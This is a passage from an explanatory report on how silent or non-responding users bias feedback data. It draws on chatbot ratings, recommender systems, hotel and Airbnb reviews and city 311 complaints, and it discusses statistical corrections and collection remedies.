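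*Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) notes that overall accuracy can hide this process because it can rise as a poorly served minority shrinks. Suppose a system is 90% accurate for the 80% of users in the majority and 70% accurate for everyone else, so its overall accuracy is 86%. If the minority falls to 5% of users and its accuracy drops to 60%, overall accuracy rises to 88.5%.

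*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) extends the question to systems that apply a fairness rule in every round. The best decision under such a rule is best only for that round, because it does not account for who will remain for the next one.

### When different audiences train different models

The same kind of cycle could operate between competing chatbots. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, propose that it has three links:

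1. People with different politics choose different models.
2. Each model learns from its own users and changes accordingly.
3. The resulting differences influence which model people choose next.

The evidence for the first link comes from a separate experiment with 1,884 Americans. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid for accurate answers. About 71% of participants returned to a model they had previously preferred.

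Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical models on feedback from simulated users. In each pair, one model had an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other had the reverse. The models wrote possible answers to 500 survey questions on which the parties differed, and each simulated user preferred the available answer most popular with their party. The researchers then tested the models on 160 other questions with large partisan gaps.

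| Model | Questions on which the pair gave different answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% |

These are averages over five runs. In every run of every model, the version trained mainly by Democrats gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats. If the direction were random, all five runs of a given model would lean that way only about 3% of the time.

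The percentages are less informative about politics because the researchers did not train pairs of models on the same mix of feedback to see how often they would differ by chance. Lighter training also reduced the divergence to 3.1% for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral.

The simulated audiences were much more uniform than real ones. If 55% of Democrats favored one answer in the survey and 45% favored another, every simulated Democrat would prefer the first. Törnberg and colleagues describe the 90/10 split as a deliberately strong test and do not present it as an estimate of how divided chatbot audiences are today.

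They also tested whether the effect spread to subjects left out of the training. When they removed a whole area, such as foreign policy, Qwen's two versions still gave different answers on 34% to 40% of questions in the removed areas, depending on the prompt format, and the differences still followed party lines. The other two models were less consistent, and Mistral showed a stable political effect mainly on economic policy and welfare.

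### What pooling changed

Törnberg and colleagues then replaced increasing shares of each audience's feedback with feedback drawn from the survey's whole population.

| Share of feedback from the whole population | Questions on which the pair gave different answers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

The experiments used one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with a single run per condition. A related test included the same condition as the first row (20 simulated users per question and no pooling) and found a divergence of 26.9% instead of 31.9%, which gives a rough idea of how much single runs can vary. The fall from 31.9% to 3.8% is much larger than that difference, but the changes from 25% to 50% pooling and from 50% to 75% may be due to chance.

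Pooling data makes models more alike, but they become more representative only if the pooled data is representative. The pool here came from survey answers. If two companies pooled volunteered feedback in which one group supplied 83% of the responses, both models would learn mainly from that group.

A company could also serve both audiences with one model that adapts to each user. In a small exploratory test, Törnberg and colleagues trained models on balanced feedback that stated each user's party. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about a fifth of the questions, while Qwen did so for only 3% to 4%. Personalization could therefore keep people on the same model while giving them politically different answers.

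### Simulating the whole cycle

To combine the links, Törnberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 users choosing among four similar models over 100 rounds. Each user and model had a political position from −1 to 1, and users tended to choose models close to their own position. Each model then moved toward the average feedback from its users, with a small pull back toward neutral:

new position = z + 0.05(f − z) − 0.01z

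Here z is the model's current position, not the tilt from the earlier illustration, and f is its users' average feedback. If a model is at 0.05 and its users' average feedback is 0.20, the model moves to 0.057. It then appeals slightly more to users on that side, and their feedback moves it further in the same direction.

Small initial differences usually grew, and models that started slightly to the left or right mostly kept their order. Shuffling feedback among the models largely stopped this growth, even though users still chose by political fit. Pooling the feedback had a similar effect, and a stronger pull toward neutral reduced the divergence.

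The main simulation assumed that users cared a great deal about political fit, near the top of the range the researchers inferred from the human experiment. With other plausible values, the skew did not grow. The result therefore shows that a spiral can occur under some conditions, but not that one is occurring in the chatbot market.

### Which links researchers have observed

Researchers have observed several parts of these cycles in real cities and services, but the evidence for users leaving and for repeated retraining comes mostly from simulations.

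| Link | Evidence | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reports bring repairs | Field experiment in Calgary | Real city, random assignment |
| Repairs bring complaints from neighbors | Trucco | Real city, random assignment |
| Responses keep recruited reporters active | Buntaine and colleagues | Real city, random assignment |
| A fix brings the same person back | Sjoberg and colleagues | Real website, correlation |
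| Poorly served users leave | Hashimoto and colleagues | Stated intentions, then simulation |
| Retraining on those who remain makes service worse for the rest | Hashimoto and colleagues | Proof and simulation |
| Political identity affects the choice of chatbot | Experiment cited by Törnberg and colleagues | Real people in an experiment |
| Different audiences push models apart | Törnberg and colleagues | Real training, simulated feedback |
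| Those differences change which model people choose | Törnberg and colleagues | Simulation |

None of these studies followed a full cycle through several rounds in a real system. The Boston study by de Benedictis-Kessner has only two sets of sidewalk scores, so it cannot show whether the greater improvement in whiter neighborhoods led to more requests and a wider gap.

An AI company could look for a cycle in its own records. After each update, it could check whether people who had never rated an answer left at a higher rate than those who had, and whether the remaining ratings came from a narrower group. To find out whether the update caused people to leave, it would have to give the new version to a random sample of users and keep the rest on the old one.

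## Correcting the data for people who stay silent

An AI company that knows its ratings come from an unusual group of users can try to correct the ratings before acting on them. Every available correction requires information that the ratings do not contain, such as how many conversations concern each topic or how often satisfied users leave a rating. The company's own records contain the topic counts, but most of the difficulty is in finding the response rates, which the records usually lack.

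### Weighting by topic or group

The simplest correction gives each group the weight it has among all conversations, instead of the weight it has in the feedback. Survey researchers call this post-stratification. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers on two topics:

| Topic | Answers | Ratings | Positive ratings | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 9,000 | 90 | 81 | 90% |
| Companionship | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
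| Total | 10,000 | 190 | 131 | 69% |

Companionship accounts for a tenth of the answers but more than half of the ratings, so it drags the raw average down to 69%. The correction multiplies each topic's share of positive ratings by its share of all answers, and adds the results:

estimated quality = (0.9 × 90%) + (0.1 × 50%) = 86%

This is right only if the rated answers on each topic are about as good as the unrated ones. If users are five times as likely to rate a bad answer as a good one, the same counts imply that 98% of the coding answers and 83% of the companionship answers were good, or 96% overall. Weighting by topic would have corrected the mix of topics but not the error from users rating bad answers more often.

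In the earlier example of app reviews, where dissatisfied men post twice as often as everyone else, 39% of the reviews are negative although only 30% of users dislike the app. Giving men and women equal weight lowers the figure only to 38%, because dissatisfied men are still overrepresented among the men who post.

Smaller groups can help if they separate people who rate for different reasons. But each group then has fewer ratings, and a topic with two ratings will look perfect, terrible or exactly average.

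### Weighting by the chance of a rating

A more general method weights each rating by the inverse of its chance of being left. If an answer had a 1% chance of attracting a rating, its rating counts for 100 answers, and if it had a 10% chance, its rating counts for 10. With N answers in total, the estimate is

estimated quality = (1/N) × sum over rated answers of (rating ÷ chance of a rating)

where a good rating is 1 and a bad one is 0. Weighting by topic is the special case in which every answer on a topic has the same chance. In the table above, that chance is 1% for coding and 10% for companionship, so the 81 and 50 positive ratings stand for 8,100 and 500 answers, or 86% of the total. The general method can also give good and bad answers on the same topic different chances, if someone knows what they are.

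Researchers worked on this problem in recommender systems, which predict what people will like from ratings they chose to leave. In August and September 2006, listeners to Yahoo's LaunchCast internet radio service could join a study that asked them each to rate ten randomly chosen songs. In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) compared these answers with ratings the same listeners had left by choice. They set aside 400 listeners to calculate how likely a song was to have a rating, given what the listener thought of it.

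| Listener's opinion of the song | Chance that a rating exists |
|---|---|
| 1 star | 1.4% |
| 2 stars | 1.1% |
| 3 stars | 2.7% |
| 4 stars | 6.3% |
| 5 stars | 22.5% |

By these figures, a one-star rating should count about 16 times as much as a five-star one. The chances depend on both whether the station played the song and whether the listener rated it. About 78% of listeners said they very often rate songs they hate, compared with 37% for songs they feel neutral about, so the chance for one-star songs is probably low because listeners could steer their station away from them.

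Marlin and colleagues then predicted how 5,000 listeners would rate the random songs. A model that did not account for why ratings were missing was off by 1.21 stars on average. One that included the measured chances as part of a model of listeners' tastes, rather than as weights, was off by 0.71. A third version learned the chances from the volunteered ratings, with the measured values only as a starting guide. It was more accurate than the first model, but its error was still much higher than 0.71 because it tended to treat almost every missing rating as a two-star opinion. Lowering the error to 0.71 therefore depended on a small random sample that the service would not normally have had.

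In *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016), Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues applied inverse weights directly. To test how well the weights measure a recommender's quality, they filled in a complete table of movie ratings, revealed about 5% of it with high ratings more likely to be shown, and evaluated recommenders with known faults.

| Recommender's fault | True error | Error from visible ratings | Error after weighting |
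|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes some one-star movies for five-star ones | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Mistakes some four-star movies for five-star ones | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

Judged by the visible ratings, the two recommenders ranked in the wrong order, because people seldom rated the bad movies on which the worse recommender failed. Weighting the ratings restored the correct order, but here the researchers knew exactly how likely each rating was to be visible, because they had set those chances themselves.

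They also trained recommenders on real ratings. For Yahoo's songs, they estimated the chances from a small part of the random sample, and weighting cut the mean squared error by 48%. For coat ratings from 290 online workers, they estimated the chances from traits such as the worker's age and the type of coat, and the error fell by 9%. The two datasets differ in many ways, so the random sample may not explain the whole difference between these results, but the difference is at least consistent with what Marlin and colleagues found.

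### When the weights are wrong

If the true chance of a rating is 1% and a company believes it is 2%, each rating counts for 50 answers instead of 100, so the weighted total includes only half the answers it should. Schnabel and colleagues showed that weighting can work with imperfect chances, as long as they are more accurate than the assumption that everyone is equally likely to respond. In their simulations, weighting did no worse than not weighting, even when the weights were estimated from a very small random sample.

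When answers have only a small chance of being rated, estimates can be unstable even if that chance is correct. If a topic has 5,000 answers and 0.1% of them get a rating, about five ratings represent the whole topic, and one user in a bad mood can move its estimate by 20 percentage points. Schnabel and colleagues suggest that deliberately overstating the smallest chances can help, because it makes the result steadier, though it adds some bias.

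Silence is harder to correct for when nobody recorded its cause. A company may estimate a user's chance of leaving a rating from the topic, the user's age and the length of the conversation, when the user actually stayed silent because they were in a hurry. Hurried users may also get worse answers because they write vaguer questions. *PUID* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, points out that inverse weights work only if the data include every factor that affects both whether users respond and what they think. Otherwise, the estimated chances differ from the true ones.

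A refinement called doubly robust estimation also predicts the ratings people did not leave, and uses the weights to correct those predictions. It is right on average if either the predictions or the estimated chances are right, and *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) notes that it has outperformed earlier methods. But an unrecorded cause can make both wrong at once. The same paper describes a more cautious approach, which requires someone to choose a distance, assumes that the true chance lies within that distance of the estimate, and trains the system for the worst case in that range.

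According to *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023), researchers can also use a few randomly collected ratings to adjust the weights, but such ratings are expensive and scarce.

### People who never respond

Inverse weighting works only if every answer has some chance of being rated. If a group never rates, the chance is zero for its answers, and dividing by zero leaves their weight undefined. The data also contain no ratings from the group to weight.

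Suppose 1,000 of a chatbot's 10,000 answers go to people who do not know that the rating buttons exist, and correct weighting shows that 7,740 of the other 9,000 were good. The ratings contain no evidence about the first 1,000, so the true total is somewhere between 7,740 and 8,740, or 77% to 87%. The formula above divides by all 10,000 answers and gives 77%, which is correct only if all 1,000 were bad. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights and gives 86%, which is correct only if the 1,000 were good at the same rate as the rest.

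A company will usually make up for missing ratings by giving more weight to ratings from similar people, for instance by letting older users who rate represent older users who don't. This may be reasonable, but people who know about the rating buttons probably differ from those who don't in other ways too, such as how much experience they have with chatbots.

### One set of ratings, two explanations

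So far the missing information has concerned particular groups. But even if everyone has some chance of responding, a count of thumbs-up and thumbs-down cannot establish how good the answers are. Suppose that 10,000 answers receive 80 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down, that users rate honestly, and that only the chance of rating differs between good and bad answers. Two quite different chatbots would produce these numbers:

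| | Good answers | Chance of a thumbs-up | Bad answers | Chance of a thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot 1 | 8,000 | 1% | 2,000 | 5% |
| Chatbot 2 | 5,000 | 1.6% | 5,000 | 2% |

Both rows give exactly 80 and 100. Let q be the share of good answers, r₊ the chance that a good answer gets a thumbs-up, and r₋ the chance that a bad one gets a thumbs-down. The company observes two quantities:

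thumbs-up = 10,000 × q × r₊

thumbs-down = 10,000 × (1 − q) × r₋

There are two equations and three unknowns, so infinitely many combinations fit. More ratings do not help, because ten times the traffic would bring 800 and 1,000, which fit the same combinations. Dividing one equation by the other shows what is missing:

q / (1 − q) = (thumbs-up ÷ thumbs-down) × κ

Here κ is r₋/r₊, or how many times as likely people are to rate a bad answer as a good one.

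| Assumed κ | Share of good answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 44% |
| 1.25 | 50% |
| 2.5 | 67% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 10 | 89% |

A company also can't safely assume that κ is above 1. Yahoo's listeners were far more likely to report an opinion if it was at the top of the scale than if it was at the bottom.

City researchers can get around a similar problem by counting duplicate reports of the same damaged tree. Private conversations usually have no duplicates to count, because a single user sees the answer once and either rates it or doesn't.

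*Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) treats missing preference data of this kind as an open problem and suggests sensitivity analysis and partial identification, which means reporting the range of values that the data allow. A company confident that κ is between 2.5 and 10 could say that 67% to 89% of its answers were good. That range may be too wide to show whether last week's update helped, but it describes the evidence more accurately than either 44% or 80%.

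### Adding outside knowledge of response rates

Morandi and Viswanathan tried to solve the problem by giving a statistical model rough information about how users respond. In the simulation described earlier, software sorted the requests into 18 topics by meaning. For each topic, the researchers drew a chance of 2% to 12% that a user would rate a good answer, then multiplied it by a factor of 1 to 10 to get the chance that a user would rate a bad one.

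For each topic, the model estimates the share of good answers and the two response rates. When a topic has few ratings, its estimates move toward the overall pattern across topics. The outside information enters as priors, which are starting assumptions that the data can revise. One prior puts the chance of rating a good answer near 7%, and the other puts κ near 2.5. Both allow a wide range around those values. The researchers gave the model no outside information about the share of good answers.

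The true share was 62.5%. The methods estimated it as follows:

| Method | Estimate | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Raw average | 26% | 36 |
| Weighting by topic | 38% | 25 |
| Separate rates for good and bad answers, the same for all topics | 85% | 22 |
| Separate rates for each topic, weak priors | 30% | 32 |
| Separate rates for each topic, informative priors | 55% | 8 |

Weighting by topic removed less than a third of the error, because simulated users within each topic were still more likely to rate bad answers than good ones. A more flexible model did not help by itself. The fourth method had the right structure, but with weak priors it could not distinguish between the many combinations that fit the data.

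The last method's 95% interval ran from 38% to 72%. Morandi and Viswanathan repeated the simulation 50 times with new response rates, and the interval contained the true value every time. The intervals were typically 40 points wide, enough to cover both a mediocre chatbot and a fairly good one. A simpler model that left out the preference for rating bad answers gave intervals about 6 points wide and missed the true value in all 50 runs.

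The simpler model also predicted the ratings almost as well. A company that chose between the two by how well they predicted new feedback could easily pick the one that was wrong by 26 points. Balachandar and colleagues saw the same problem in New York, where the model that best predicted 311 reports was nearly useless for predicting what inspectors found.

The errors also depended on how strongly users preferred to rate bad answers:

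| Largest possible κ | Raw average | Weighting by topic | Informative priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

The paper's abstract gives the error as 4 to 13 points with the priors and 25 to 43 for the raw average, but the 25 should be 2.5. This matters because in the first row, where users rated good and bad answers equally often, the error was five times as large with the priors as with the raw average.

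The results are also less impressive compared with a fixed guess. Always answering 50% would have given an error of 12.5 points in every row. The model's error was smaller in the middle two rows, the same in the first and slightly larger in the last.

The simulation was easier than real life in some ways. About 17% of answers received a rating, compared with 0.6% on Google's coding assistant and 0.1% for Meta's hearts. The average chance of rating a good answer was 7%, exactly where the researchers had centered their prior. They also dropped 49% of the answers because the requests did not fit any topic. In a real product, the unusual requests dropped this way might come disproportionately from users who are already underrepresented in the feedback.

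### Can a company read the rates off its dashboard?

Morandi and Viswanathan say that an operator can set the priors from its own feedback channel, without having anyone judge any answers. That would be a remarkable result, because the operator would already have the data needed to find the quantity missing from the equations.

But a dashboard shows the share of all answers that received a thumbs-up, and the model requires the share of *good* answers that did. Calculating this requires knowing what share of answers are good, which is what the company is trying to find out. The researchers acknowledge this and propose assuming, when setting the priors, that about half of the answers are good. The chance of rating a good answer is then twice the thumbs-up rate, and κ is the number of thumbs-down divided by the number of thumbs-up.

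With 80 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down, the shortcut gives a 1.6% chance of rating a good answer and a κ of 1.25. These are the rates of Chatbot 2, for which half of the answers are good. The same thing happens with any dashboard. If κ is thumbs-down ÷ thumbs-up, then

q / (1 − q) = (thumbs-up ÷ thumbs-down) × (thumbs-down ÷ thumbs-up) = 1

and q is always 50%. The shortcut returns the assumption that went into it.

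The researchers reply that the assumption does little harm because their priors are wide enough to cover any chatbot whose share of good answers is between 30% and 70%, a range they consider wider than is reasonable for a commercial product. But their paper opens with a deployed system whose ratings suggested 34% good answers when the true figure was 83%. If that system is treated as a single group, its real κ would be about 9.5. The shortcut would estimate it at 1.9, and the prior makes any value above about 6 very unlikely.

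The paper also cites industry surveys in which negative feedback is 1.5 to 6 times as common as positive. This appears to be another ratio of counts, so it has the same problem. Even if it measured κ directly, the 80 positive and 100 negative ratings would be compatible with anywhere from 55% to 83% of answers being good.

Morandi and Viswanathan argue more convincingly that response rates depend largely on the design of the feedback buttons, and may therefore stay fairly stable while the chatbot changes. If so, a company could measure the rates once, for instance by surveying a random sample of users, and use them to correct later ratings, though it would need to check occasionally that the rates had not changed. The researchers recommend comparing the estimate with a small set of answers that people have judged, where one exists.

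### Finding harmed groups from reports

Sometimes an operator only needs to know whether a problem affects one group more than others, not how common it is. A rough limit on how much groups differ in their reporting can be enough for that. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a test based on this idea that compares a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who uses the system.

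Suppose a group makes up 10% of users and sends 30% of the reports, so it is overrepresented by a factor β of 3. Its members might suffer more harm, or they might just report more readily. If they send at most b times as many reports per harm as the average user, then

group's rate of harm ÷ average rate of harm ≥ β / b

If b is 2, the group suffers at least 1.5 times the average rate of harm. If b could be as high as 3, the reports don't show that the group is harmed more than average. The operator doesn't have to estimate the reporting rates, but it must justify a limit on how much they differ.

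The test can run continuously as reports arrive. Repeated checking normally creates a risk of false alarms, because a coincidence will eventually turn up. One version controls this risk by treating the evidence as a bet. To test whether a group's share of reports is above 20%, the operator starts with an imaginary dollar and multiplies it by 1.8 for each report from the group and by 0.8 for every other report. If the true share is 20% or less, the stake does not grow on average. To watch 29 groups with at most a 10% chance of any false alarm, the operator flags a group when its stake reaches 29/0.1, or $290. The stake for a group that sends 40% of the reports would typically reach $290 after about 56 reports in total. Dai and colleagues' version also adjusts the size of the bet over time.

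The researchers applied the test to reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, in the US government's database of adverse events after vaccination. For COVID-19 vaccines, the test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 on March 23, 2021, after only 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on May 8, after 241. Later studies confirmed that young men had the highest risk.

This is a real sequence of reports, but the researchers chose the condition already knowing the outcome. The database also differs from most complaint systems because health professionals and manufacturers must report certain events. Once doctors had heard that young men were at risk, they may have looked harder for cases among them, which would raise b during the test.

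The second application combined real mortgage decisions with simulated reports. The researchers took about 183,000 applicants whom three large US lenders had turned down in 2019, and looked for groups that were especially likely to be refused despite healthy finances. In one simulation, applicants with healthier finances were more likely to report a refusal. A higher threshold for β protects against larger differences in reporting, but it also requires many more reports:

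| Threshold for β | Average reports before the first alarm | Flagged group's true risk, relative to average |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 | 1.70 |
| 1.4 | 1,542 | 1.77 |
| 1.6 | 4,157 | 1.82 |
| 1.8 | 16,425 | 1.98 |

The flagged groups did face more unjustified refusals. For the betting test, this held even when the researchers made less deserving applicants report most. A faster, approximate test was less reliable, and in one such case the groups it flagged had a risk only 5% above average. The simulations also used generous reporting rates, with 90% of the healthiest refused applicants reporting in the example above.

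A serious weakness of the test is that it can miss harm to people who stay silent. If a group suffers harm at twice the average rate but is half as likely to report it, its share of the reports equals its share of users, and the test does not flag it. Because the test can flag a group only if its members report enough of the harm, the lack of a flag is not evidence that a quiet group is safe.

The operator must also know who uses the system. An AI company could often work this out for languages or types of conversation, but outsiders don't know how many men and women use a particular app, so they could not run the test on its reviews. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose public systems that would collect and combine individual reports about AI. They list three ways to deal with uneven reporting: accept the reports as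 they are, assume a limit on how uneven the reporting is, or look for outside information, for example by verifying some of the reports. They know of no such system in mainstream use for AI.

### From an average to a training set

Errors in the weights can cancel out when correcting an average. If the weights make coding answers look 5 points too good and an equal number of writing answers look 5 points too bad, the average is still right. But a reward model trained with those weights would learn both mistakes, and both would affect a chatbot trained on its scores. Training therefore needs the right weight for each kind of answer.

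The method is also easy to apply to training. Training adjusts a model to reduce its total error on the examples, and the developer divides each example's error by the chance that the example would appear in the data. Schnabel and colleagues trained their recommenders this way, using the same weights that corrected the averages.

Silence needs separate treatment when, as in Meta's experiment with hearts, the training data record every answer without a reaction as a negative example. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) separates two events that such data combine. A user copies or likes an answer only if they both approve of it and take the trouble to act:

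chance of a reaction = chance of approval × chance that someone who approves will act

The pothole identity also applies here, with approval in place of incidence. Suppose 60% of users approve of a companionable answer and 0.5% of those users leave a heart, while 90% approve of a spreadsheet answer and 0.05% of those users leave one. Per 100,000 views, the companionable answer gets 300 hearts and the spreadsheet answer gets 45. A model that predicts hearts will score the companionable answer almost seven times as high, although fewer people approve of it. Dividing each answer's hearts per view by the chance that an approving user leaves a heart recovers the approval rates of 60% and 90%.

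The estimated chance that a user gives feedback also has to be accurate for different answers to the same request. On Meta's chatbot, for example, farewells attracted extra hearts. The weight should cancel those extra hearts if people liked the messages no better and were merely reacting as they left, but canceling them would remove a real preference if people enjoyed a warm goodbye. The hearts are the same in both cases, so the two-explanations problem also arises for single phrases.

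*CausalRM* uses estimated chances of feedback to reweight a reward model's training examples, and also corrects for mistaken ratings. It reports that chatbots then trained with the reward model improved by 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on a second benchmark, both of which test safety. These results are an encouraging sign of the training signal's quality, but they do not measure whether users who never rate anything would prefer the resulting chatbots.

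Weights can also lose their effect in large neural networks. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) found that weights influenced a network early in training, but that the influence faded once the network could classify all its training examples correctly. This is roughly because a network has almost no error on an example it already fits, and multiplying that error by 100 still leaves very little to learn from. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes similar findings for transformers, the type of network behind chatbots.

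Developers have some ways around this. Byrd and Lipton partly restored the effect with regularization, which penalizes a network for extreme internal values, but they saw no principled way to choose the amount that would produce the intended weighting. Stopping the training early also preserves more of the effect. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang and Chatterji (2021) traced the problem to the usual error formula, under which an example's error shrinks exponentially as the network's confidence grows. When they used a formula that made the error shrink more slowly, the weights kept working, both in their theory for simpler models and in experiments with neural networks.

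The effect of the weights may fade less in reward models trained on reactions. A user may happen to press a heart on one answer and not on a nearly identical one, so a network can't fit every example without memorizing these chance differences. Nobody appears to have measured this on a company's real ratings. Developers would have to check whether the trained model's scores had moved toward the underrepresented group, since the weights in the code show only the intended correction.

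Large weights are riskier in training than in an average. If only two speakers of a language rated any answers, and each rating counts for 500 conversations, the average for that language will be unreliable, but its margin of error will show this. A reward model trained on the same ratings provides no margin of error. It may learn from those two people that everyone who speaks the language likes short answers with a joke at the end.

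## Changing how complaints are collected and acted on

Weighting can correct for people who rarely give feedback, but not for people who never do. To learn what they think, an operator has to ask them or inspect the problem directly. The operator can also limit how much the most vocal users count, and rely less on complaints when deciding what to fix first.

### Inviting customers to review

The most direct remedy is to survey a random sample of users. The sample need not be large, because 1,000 answers give a margin of error of about 3 points on a percentage, whether a product has ten thousand users or a billion. The harder problem is that many of the people asked will not answer.

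Karaman was able to measure who does answer, because the hotel group in the study first surveyed its guests privately. Between January 2014 and May 2015, 389,789 guests scored their stay from 1 to 10. The company then invited about a quarter of them, chosen at random, to post a public review. Karaman's coefficients imply the following chances of posting one:

| Private score | Not invited | Invited |
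|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 59% |
| 7 | 0.2% | 37% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 60% |

The unhappiest guests were more than six times as likely as guests who gave a 7 to post a review when uninvited, and 1.6 times as likely when invited. Invitations made the spread of ratings more representative, but the average was no more accurate, because invited and uninvited reviews overstated guests' private satisfaction by the same amount.

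A company that emails its customers unprompted should expect far fewer replies. These guests had just completed a survey, and the hotel's software had already filled in a star rating for them.

Inviting reviews can also make criticism less visible. When the hotel group began inviting reviews for its own website, one-star reviews of its hotels on TripAdvisor fell. Unhappy guests had complained on the group's site instead, where fewer travelers compare hotels.

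### Paying for reviews

From April 2014 to May 2016, Airbnb tested paying guests for reviews. Fradkin and Holtz (2022), in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, analyzed about 655,000 listings that had no reviews and whose guest had not left one within eight or nine days of checkout. Airbnb randomly chose half the listings and emailed their guests an offer of a $25 coupon for a review. Guests of the other listings got an ordinary reminder.

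The coupon raised the share of guests who left a review from 24% to 37%, so 63% still left none. The average rating fell from 4.48 stars to 4.41. If the coupon only added reviews and changed none, the additional ones averaged about 4.3 stars, so the guests it brought in were only slightly less happy than those who reviewed without payment. They also tended to have taken shorter and cheaper trips, perhaps because $25 matters more to people on a budget.

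The additional reviews did not increase the number of nights sold by listings in the coupon group, and Fradkin and Holtz could not detect a change in revenue or complaints. They put the cost at roughly $250,000, or about $6 per additional review. The reviews had little effect partly because Airbnb at the time showed an average rating only after three reviews and rounded it to the nearest half star, so one slightly more critical review seldom changed what the next guest saw. Most listings also soon received other reviews.

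Airbnb achieved some of the same effects without coupons. In July 2014, it began hiding hosts' and guests' reviews of each other until both had written one or 14 days had passed. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) found that people then reviewed more, retaliated less and gave lower ratings. This is useful evidence for any system where people keep quiet because they fear a reaction. But here too, the more candid reviews did not noticeably help guests avoid poor listings.

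Payment and invitations do not always lower ratings. Marinescu, Chamberlain and colleagues (2021), in *Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Employer Reviews*, found that paid-for ratings on Glassdoor, a site where people review their employers, were less extreme than voluntary ones. Karaman cites earlier research in which invited reviews were more positive than uninvited ones, the opposite of Airbnb's result. Whether the average rises or falls depends on who was not leaving reviews before, so an operator cannot assume that silent users are happier or unhappier than the people it already hears from.

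### Encouraging residents to report

Once a week from April to October, dozens of city workers and volunteers from partner groups in Buffalo, New York, visit two or three blocks of a low-income neighborhood. During these visits, which the city calls Clean Sweeps, some go door to door asking about problems while others haul trash, trim trees and board up vacant houses. According to the Bloomberg Harvard City Leadership Initiative's *When Residents Report* (2025), over the next six months residents were 9% more likely than residents of similar properties elsewhere to report problems such as trash and graffiti to 311, and 42% more likely to report drug crime to 911.

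*The Effects of a Place-Based Intervention on Resident Reporting of Crime* (Dickens, Greifer and colleagues, 2025) covers 77,955 households. The researchers found no difference in reports of other crimes or other service needs, so the visits did not make people more willing to report problems in general.

More reports could mean more problems rather than more willingness to report them. That is unlikely for trash and graffiti, which crews had just removed. It is harder to rule out for drug dealing, although the researchers conclude that reporting rose and crime did not. The city did not choose the blocks at random, and matching similar properties cannot adjust for unrecorded differences. The study also cannot separate the effect of the conversations from that of the cleanup, which matters for cost because a leaflet is much cheaper than a work crew.

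*Information, Service Delivery, and Citizen Engagement* (Schonholzer, Vatter and Wang, 2026) describes a randomized trial in San Diego in which researchers left door hangers about the city's 311 app, Get It Done, on randomly chosen streets. The hangers went to every home on some of these streets and to half the homes on others. Some residents who answered a doorstep survey also received a card promising $5 to $20 for reporting a pothole, payable only if the city closed the case within 60 days. The trial's registration, last updated in September 2026, contains no results.

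If the door hangers work, San Diego will have more reports to handle on top of its existing backlog. The city had almost 85,000 open cases in March 2026, some up to a decade old, according to Axios' *How San Diego's Get It Done app isn't getting it done* (2026). In Kampala, people who got no response sent fewer reports. If San Diego invites residents to report and then leaves them waiting, people in the quietest neighborhoods could conclude that reporting is pointless.

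Adding languages and channels is a more common remedy, but it has less evidence behind it. Neighborhoods with more limited-English speakers report fewer heating problems, so translating the complaint form is reasonable, but it may not close the gap, for example if those residents stay silent because they distrust the city. A new app can widen the difference between groups if most of the people who adopt it are those who already called.

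### Inspecting without waiting for a complaint

Liu and colleagues propose three ways for New York's parks department to compensate for slow reporting without changing how residents behave. The department could rank trees by when the damage probably occurred, give more staff to neighborhoods with long reporting delays, or send inspectors to those neighborhoods before anyone calls. It was considering all three when the study came out, but the researchers report no trial of any of them.

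Ranking repairs by the probable date of damage would cost almost nothing. Suppose residents report a dangerous tree in Manhattan on Monday and a similar one in Queens on Tuesday. With estimated reporting delays of 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 in Queens, the Queens tree probably broke first, so it would go first in the queue. However, the estimates are unreliable for any single tree, and the gap between the boroughs is also uncertain, so the department could move the wrong trees down the list.

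Proactive inspection does not depend on that estimate, and it is the only one of the three proposals that can find trees nobody ever reports. Its drawback is cost. New York's parks department plans to visit every block over a nine-year cycle to decide where to plant trees, but finding hanging branches would require much more frequent visits.

A city can save money by inspecting a sample of its streets. Residents' reports put the two districts, A with 100 potholes and B with 200, in the wrong order. If inspectors checked a random tenth of the streets in each, they would expect to find about 10 potholes in District A and 20 in District B. Assuming the potholes are scattered independently, the inspectors would rank the districts correctly about 97% of the time. The city could use the sample to decide how to divide its crews between the districts, but it would still need reports to locate the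 other potholes.

These rounds take inspectors away from answering requests, and New York's parks department already leaves more than a third of tree requests uninspected. Some people who reported a problem would wait longer so that the city could look for problems nobody had reported.

### Counting people instead of messages

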